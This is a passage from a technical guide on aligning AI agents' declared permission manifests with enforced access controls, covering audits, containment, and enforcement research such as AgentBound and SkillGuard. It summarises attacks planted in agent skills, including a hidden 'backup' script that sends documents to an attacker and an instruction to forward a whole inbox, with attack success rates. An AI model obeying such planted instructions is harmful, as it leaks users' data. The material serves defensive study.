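| Last-accessed information for services | The latest attempt to use each service | No | Can't show which files or tables the agent used |
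| Last-accessed information for actions | The latest attempt at each management action it tracks, such as deleting a storage folder | No | Doesn't cover reading or writing data |
| IAM Access Analyzer's unused-access findings | Roles, credentials and permissions that have gone unused for a set number of days | No | Depends on the last-accessed information, and costs extra |
| CloudTrail | Individual requests | Yes | The operator has to compare them with the permissions |

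The analyser is the most convenient for regular reviews because it produces a new finding whenever something passes the time limit. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that the analyser draws on last-accessed information, so it has the same gaps. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, the analyser works out what a role may use from the role's attached policies. It doesn't read the agent's manifest, so it can't report a permission that the manifest declares but AWS never granted.

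AWS's "last accessed" data also counts every attempt to use a service, including denied ones, so a permission can look regularly used even if requests have been denied every week for a year. AWS directs customers to CloudTrail to check whether a request succeeded.

The operator's probes count as attempts too, because they run under the agent's identity. They can make a service look active when the agent never uses it in its work. Labelling the probes lets the operator exclude them when searching a detailed log, but doesn't remove them from the last-accessed dates.

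An unused-access report could, in principle, reveal a prohibition that the agent obeys but AWS doesn't enforce. If AWS lets the reporting agent read payroll and the agent never does, that access is unused. But suppose the payroll and sales files are both in Amazon S3, AWS's storage service. The report on services will count S3 as used because the agent reads sales files every week, and the report on actions doesn't cover reading files, so neither report will show the unused payroll access.

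An agent may still need a permission it hasn't used recently. If it opens a year-end folder every January, a report with a 90-day limit will list that access as unused by May. AWS keeps at least 400 days of information about services in regions it has tracked for that long, which is enough to include the previous January. The agent may also have stopped using a permission because it kept getting denials, and a probe can show whether the permission still works.

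## Correcting mismatches and preventing new ones

Suppose a probe has confirmed that the reporting agent can read the payroll table, which its manifest forbids. The operator should block that access before asking the finance director what she currently authorises, because she may take a day to answer and the agent could read the table in the meantime. If she does authorise the access, the operator should restore it and correct the manifest. Otherwise, the block should stay in place.

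### Which mismatches to contain first

A prohibition that isn't enforced usually needs fixing before a permission that is wrongly refused. Zhou and Zhang note that controls that block permitted work still preserve the policy's restrictions, whereas allowing an action outside the policy requires additional authorisation. If an agent can't save a summary, the summary can go out a day late, but nobody can take back a salary list that has reached the wrong people.

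*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference model for organisations that run agents, requires two signatures before a policy change that gives agents more authority can take effect. One officer can take authority away immediately, and the other officers hear about it afterwards. The reasoning is that a refusal creates no new security risk.

A refusal can still do other kinds of harm. If an agent passes on fault alarms, an hour of blocked messages may be worse than a week of excess access to the canteen menu. The operator should rank mismatches by the damage another day's delay could do, and keep any emergency block narrow. For payroll, that means blocking one login from one table rather than shutting down the agent.

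Closing the table doesn't undo earlier access. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking access stops future reads but doesn't delete data the workflow has already stored or cancel a request that a service has already received. The operator should also search the database log for past payroll queries and hold any queued job that might send the results somewhere.

### Correcting each of the four cases

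If the finance director says that the agent has no reason to access payroll, the administrator makes the emergency block permanent, removes the agent's access to any views that show salaries, and then repeats the probes on every route. The manifest line stays as it is because it was already correct.

If she has approved a headcount report, the prohibition is out of date and the manifest must change, often along with the enforced permissions. The new line should record exactly what she approved, such as staff numbers by department, rather than "allow payroll". The old login gave access to the whole table, which is more than she approved, so the administrator should restore access only to a view containing those numbers.

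When the system refuses a permission that the agent is declared to have, the case goes to the head of reporting. If she wants the weekly file, the administrator gives the agent's account write access to reports/. A hurried administrator may grant access to the parent folder instead, which fixes the refusal but unintentionally opens several other folders. The follow-up probes should therefore check that the agent can write to reports/ and still can't write to the folders beside it.

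If she has frozen the folder, the operator leaves the block in place and removes the write permission from the manifest. The operator also has to correct copies of that permission in the system prompt, in other agents' manifests and in any notes the agent has saved. A line such as "no writing to reports/ until the audit ends on 30 November" is better than just deleting the permission, because it shows later readers that the restriction was deliberate.

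### Why the manifest shouldn't just copy the controls

An administrator can remove any mismatch by editing the manifest to match what the system enforces, but this can also remove a safeguard. For payroll, the edit would delete the prohibition, and the agent's obedience to that prohibition was the only thing keeping it out of the salary data. An automated comparison would then show no mismatch, and every probe would pass.

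The edit also hides the mistake from people. Next year's auditor will see that the manifest and the database both allow payroll queries and will reasonably assume that finance agreed, when in fact the access came from a fault in the database and nobody decided to allow it.

The edit makes D equal to E, but it does not ensure that E lies within A, the authorised actions, as the company needs.

Applying the same shortcut to permissions does harm that is harder to notice. If the administrator deletes "write reports/" from the declared permissions because the writes keep failing, the agent stops trying and the head of reporting never gets her file.

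### Ways to keep the two sides together

Five methods can stop a corrected mismatch from coming back, and each leaves a different gap.

| Method | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the declaration from the enforced policy | Software that can read every enforcement point | Both sides can be wrong together |
| Enforce the manifest itself | Checks on every route, and a complete manifest | An omission causes a refusal, and an extra entry gives excess access |
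| Let the agent query its current permissions | A query service and extra calls | The service reports access that somebody granted by mistake |
| Put versions and expiry dates on declarations | Staff time for renewals | Authorisation changes before the date, or a needed permission lapses |
| Block releases that fail a comparison | Delays and false alarms | Somebody changes a control outside a release |

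Generating a declaration from the enforced policy automates the shortcut described above. It works well for telling an agent which actions will succeed, but it would list access to the open payroll table as permitted. An operator who uses it should keep the prohibitions in a separate file that their owners approve, and compare the generated list with that file.

A generator can start from the owner's wishes instead. Marro and colleagues built one for websites that takes rules in ordinary language, such as "don't let agents register an account", finds the page elements they concern, and writes the manifest. They suggest running it whenever the site changes. Starting from the owner's rules avoids copying a fault in the controls into the manifest, but the manifest will omit any button that the generator fails to recognise.

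Other generators start from program code. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) presents PrivLess, which analyzes the code of small cloud applications, determines the minimum access their calls need, and compares that with the access their developers granted. PrivLess depends on a table that matches each call to the permissions it needs. The researchers had to combine six methods to build the table, partly because the official documentation omits some permissions.

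A program's code shows what it does, which may be more than its user wants. *SkillScope* (2026) created 16,743 user tasks for real skills and confirmed that 7,033 of them involved actions the task didn't need. A manifest that accurately listed everything in those skills' code would permit the unnecessary actions too.

### How accurate generated manifests are

*AgentBound* tested whether language models can write manifests for MCP servers. One model reads a server's code and documentation and drafts five manifests, and a second model merges them. Two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 popular servers, 24 each, and compared them with the generated ones on 17 kinds of access. The handwritten and generated manifests agreed on 787 of 816 judgements, or 96%.

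That figure flatters the generator. Most servers use only a few of the 17 kinds of access, so an empty manifest would probably have agreed about 80% of the time. Small error rates also add up over a whole manifest. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all 17 entries right would be:

```
(787 / 816)^17  ≈  0.54
```

This predicts about 26 perfect manifests out of 48, and the real number was 28. Of the other 20, 14 had a single error, and the worst had four. An operator who enforced all 48 without review would have been enforcing 20 faulty manifests. (Only one person wrote each reference manifest, so some of the errors may be the human's.)

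It is less clear whether the generator more often omits necessary entries or adds unnecessary ones. The paper reports 23 omissions, which would block something a server needs, and 6 unnecessary entries. Omissions lower recall and unnecessary entries lower precision, so recall over all the judgements should be lower than precision. But the paper reports a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.96, so at least one of these results is probably wrong or calculated in an unusual way.

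The researchers also sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers. The only complaints in the replies were about unnecessary entries, which again suggests that the manifests' errors are mostly extras. But 74% of the developers didn't reply. The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% comes from 17 acceptances among 21 verdicts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 95%.

No later study seems to have repeated the comparison with handwritten manifests. The closest later evidence, from *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), concerns a simpler kind of code analysis. A scanner that only read the code missed all seven JavaScript servers in a test set, but running them in a sandbox exposed every one.

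### Enforcing the manifest

AgentBound can also enforce the manifests. It runs each server in a container, an isolated environment that starts with no access to the user's files or network. The manifest lists kinds of access, such as reading files, and the user then approves particular folders or websites. If the server needs a kind of access the manifest doesn't list, AgentBound stops the run.

The container added less than a millisecond to typical operations and a few hundred milliseconds to start-up. It blocked all nine test attacks that tried to access resources beyond those permitted. It couldn't stop an attack through a database that the server needed, because the manifest allowed that access.

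*SkillGuard* enforces manifests for skills. Each manifest entry names a capability, such as posting data to the web, and specifies whether to allow it, deny it or ask the user. An entry can also carry limits, such as a list of permitted folders. Before each tool call, SkillGuard works through these checks:

1. It translates the tool's name into one of its standard capabilities, because different harnesses have different names for the same tool.
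2. It looks for an entry that covers this capability and whose limits fit the call.
3. It follows that entry. In the tests, it blocked calls that no entry covered and approved every request to confirm a declared capability.
4. If the call is a shell command, a second agent with read-only access examines the command and any scripts it would run. SkillGuard checks each capability they need, and blocks the command if the analysis fails.

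The last check covers access through the shell, which rules for file tools often miss. In one test, an attacker had added a "backup" step to a skill for editing Word documents, and the step's script sent the document to the attacker's server. SkillGuard blocked the script because the skill's manifest didn't include posting to the web.

The SkillGuard evaluation covered 50 skills and three coding agents, using both attacks that blended into a skill's instructions and attacks that stood out from them. Each arrow runs from the result without SkillGuard to the result with it.

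| Agent | Blended attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 39 → 27 of 50 | 28 → 18 of 50 | 39 → 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI | 12 → 3 of 50 | 24 → 7 of 50 | 40 → 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code | 2 → 1 of 50 | 3 → 2 of 50 | 29 → 29 of 41 |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

The lost work on Codex CLI amounts to one task in five, though the paper calls it slight. The researchers suggest that SkillGuard blocked legitimate steps because the manifests left out capabilities those steps needed. Two of the researchers had written the manifests by hand, independently, and had agreed closely. If careful people leave out capabilities that a skill needs, enforcing ordinary developers' manifests will probably cause many refusals.

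SkillGuard also increased token use by 24.7% on average. Codex CLI took nearly twice as long, partly because it made new plans after each refusal. Claude Code usually stopped after a refusal, so it finished sooner. The tests used small models that are no longer current.

Many of the attacks that still succeeded used permissions the skill already had. One email-sending skill contained an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, which requires the same capabilities as sending an ordinary message. The researchers propose listing the permitted web addresses in the manifest. That would help, but somebody would have to keep the list up to date.

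Enforcement also changes what developers declare. Android developers requested more permissions than they needed, and Pandey and colleagues report the same of every enforced permission system they reviewed. An operator who starts enforcing manifests should expect fewer missing permissions and more unnecessary ones over time.

Most research on enforcement takes the policy as given. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that none of the enforcement papers it surveyed examined what happens when the policy is wrong. It says mistakes in writing policies are plausibly as large a source of risk as failures to enforce them.

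### Permission queries and expiry dates

An agent that can query its current permissions doesn't have to rely on an old manifest. Before drafting the weekly summary, the reporting agent could learn that reports/ is read-only and ask where to put the file. Permissions can change between the query and the action, so the enforcement point still has to check the action.

If the query service checks only the enforced controls, it will return "yes" for the open payroll table. An agent should therefore treat "yes" only as a prediction that the action will work, and "no" as a reason to change its plan. A better service would return the owner's decision and its date, but owners would have to record every decision in it.

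Expiry dates help with permissions that people forget to withdraw. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that request more access as they gain features and keep it all when features are removed. SkillGuard's policy format includes an expiry field for this purpose. The date should apply to the control that enforces the permission as well as to the manifest, or the login will outlast the permission. Prohibitions shouldn't expire automatically, because if someone forgot to renew a ban on payroll access, the agent would be able to use payroll. A lapsed permission only causes a refusal, which somebody will notice.

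Version numbers let software detect an old copy, but only if something compares the versions. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent at a financial institution that applied identity checks to customers. A new policy dropped some of the checks, but until a person approved it for the agent's use, the agent retrieved the old version and kept requiring the dropped checks. The institution's internal auditors found the problem, which its monitoring had missed.

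In that case the delay caused only unnecessary checks. If the new policy had added a check, the agent would have let people through without it. This is a good reason to apply restrictions at once and delay only new permissions, as the AAM/5C model does. The institution could also have set an alert for any policy left unapproved for more than a day.

Under the AAM/5C model, an operator reverses a faulty change by publishing the old text again with a new version number and revoking any credentials issued under the faulty version. Agents reject policies below a minimum version number, so reusing the old number would mean lowering that minimum, which could bring back permissions that have since been revoked.

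### Checks before a release

A company can also refuse to release an agent until its declared and actual permissions match. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes recording everything an agent is authorized to do in a versioned file, so that software can compare each release with the last. The comparison would catch a new tool that can write files, a credential with wider access, or a removed approval step, even if the model and the application code hadn't changed.

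The comparison won't always give a clear result. *SkillConsist* (2026), a method for comparing what a skill claims with what it does, labels each claim supported, contradicted or unknown. Blocking every release with an unknown result would stop many harmless ones. The operator could instead block contradictions automatically and send unknowns about serious matters, such as payroll, to a person.

*AgenticOS* (2026) points out that no method can predict the behaviour of arbitrary code in every case, so a check before release can always miss differences between an agent's code and its manifest. The operating system it proposes therefore keeps monitoring agents after admitting them.

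A badly built test can also pass a change it should catch. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that has replaced broad credentials with narrow ones for each task. A coding agent working from an old copy of the code adds a feature that uses the broad credential. All the tests pass because they use a mock permission system that approves every tool. A release test should use the real permission system and include at least one action that the system should refuse.

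Scheduled probes are worth keeping whichever other methods the company adopts, because they can catch changes that release checks miss, such as an administrator resetting the database permissions between releases.

### Rules that users write themselves

With a personal agent, the user is the one entitled to decide what it may do, so letting users write the rules seems an obvious way to keep the declared permissions consistent with what they have authorised. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

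One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions a model had flagged, which included all seven unrequested ones. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| Group | People | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
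| Approved every action | 34 | 59.6% |
| Reviewed what a model flagged | 44 | 53.9% |
| Wrote rules in advance | 35 | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved everything (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between the rule writers and the second group wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent on the rules.

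The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the agent asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a user's approval and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Users authorise an action by approving it, so one could argue that these weren't failures, and Yan accepts that the approvals broke no rule. But before the simulation, participants had also said how they would want an agent to handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, the agent asked about an unrequested action for which the participant had answered "never", and participants approved 24 of these. The study can't distinguish people who had changed their minds from those who clicked without thinking much. The participants also had no real money or messages at stake.

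The categories were broad, so "ask" was a sensible choice for spending, since "never" would have blocked the airport taxi along with the lounge pass. That breadth explains less about the choices for private information. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never" there, although it would have blocked nothing they had requested. They couldn't have known that in advance. Yan suggests offering narrower rules based on what a user keeps approving, such as messages to one person.

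Rules like these also need software that identifies which tools spend money or delete things. Separately from the user study, Yan built a mapper that uses a language model to categorize each tool from its name, description and input format. On 100 tools it hadn't seen, chosen to include difficult ones, its full set of action labels matched the human labels 69% of the time. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked.

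Sending uncertain cases to the user only reduced the misses to 11%, because the model's confidence was often high when it was wrong. Its labels also varied between runs. When Yan classified ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels across runs, while each of ten easy tools always kept the same ones. Since the mapper doesn't receive the details of a particular call, it can't distinguish a harmless use of a general-purpose tool from a dangerous one. The reporting agent's query tool has this problem, because its name and description are the same whether it reads sales or salaries.
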